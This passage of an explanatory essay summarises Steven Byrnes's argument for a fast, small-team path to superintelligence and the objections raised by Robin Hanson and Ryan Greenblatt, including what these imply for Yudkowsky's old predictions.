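Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, has made the fullest recent case for something like Yudkowsky's 2008 picture. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that superintelligence will come from a kind of AI very different from language models, with a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet. His main evidence is the human cortex, which can learn to speak, run companies and do physics, and which let people invent language, science and industry without an older civilisation's writings to copy. He expects the new kind of AI to need surprisingly little computing power to train. He also expects that getting from a version that seems unimportant to superintelligence will take little further research, so one small team could do it before many people noticed.

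Hanson had already replied to the argument from the cortex in 2011. He asked his audience to imagine people with somewhat better brains, left on their own in a forest. He thought ordinary humans would still outcompete them because of everything society has accumulated. People did invent science without outside help, but it took very large numbers of them many thousands of years. Byrnes and Yudkowsky can answer that an AI would not need so long. AlphaGo Zero went through centuries of human learning in three days, though only in a game it could practice by playing against itself.

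Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a different objection in the comments on Byrnes's post. He argued that people will have a weaker version of a much better kind of AI before anyone has the complete version. They would probably combine the weaker version with language models, so it would speed up existing trends and might not leap past them. Byrnes's argument holds only if the weaker versions are nearly useless, so that nobody bothers to combine them with anything. The history of neural networks gives some support to both positions. Most AI researchers thought them unpromising for decades, but other groups took them up within a few years once they started to work well in 2012.

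If Byrnes is right, language models are the wrong kind of AI to provide much evidence about how a foom would go. The growth in team sizes and budgets would then count little against Yudkowsky's prediction, but he could no longer use GPT-3's generality as evidence that he had beaten Hanson.
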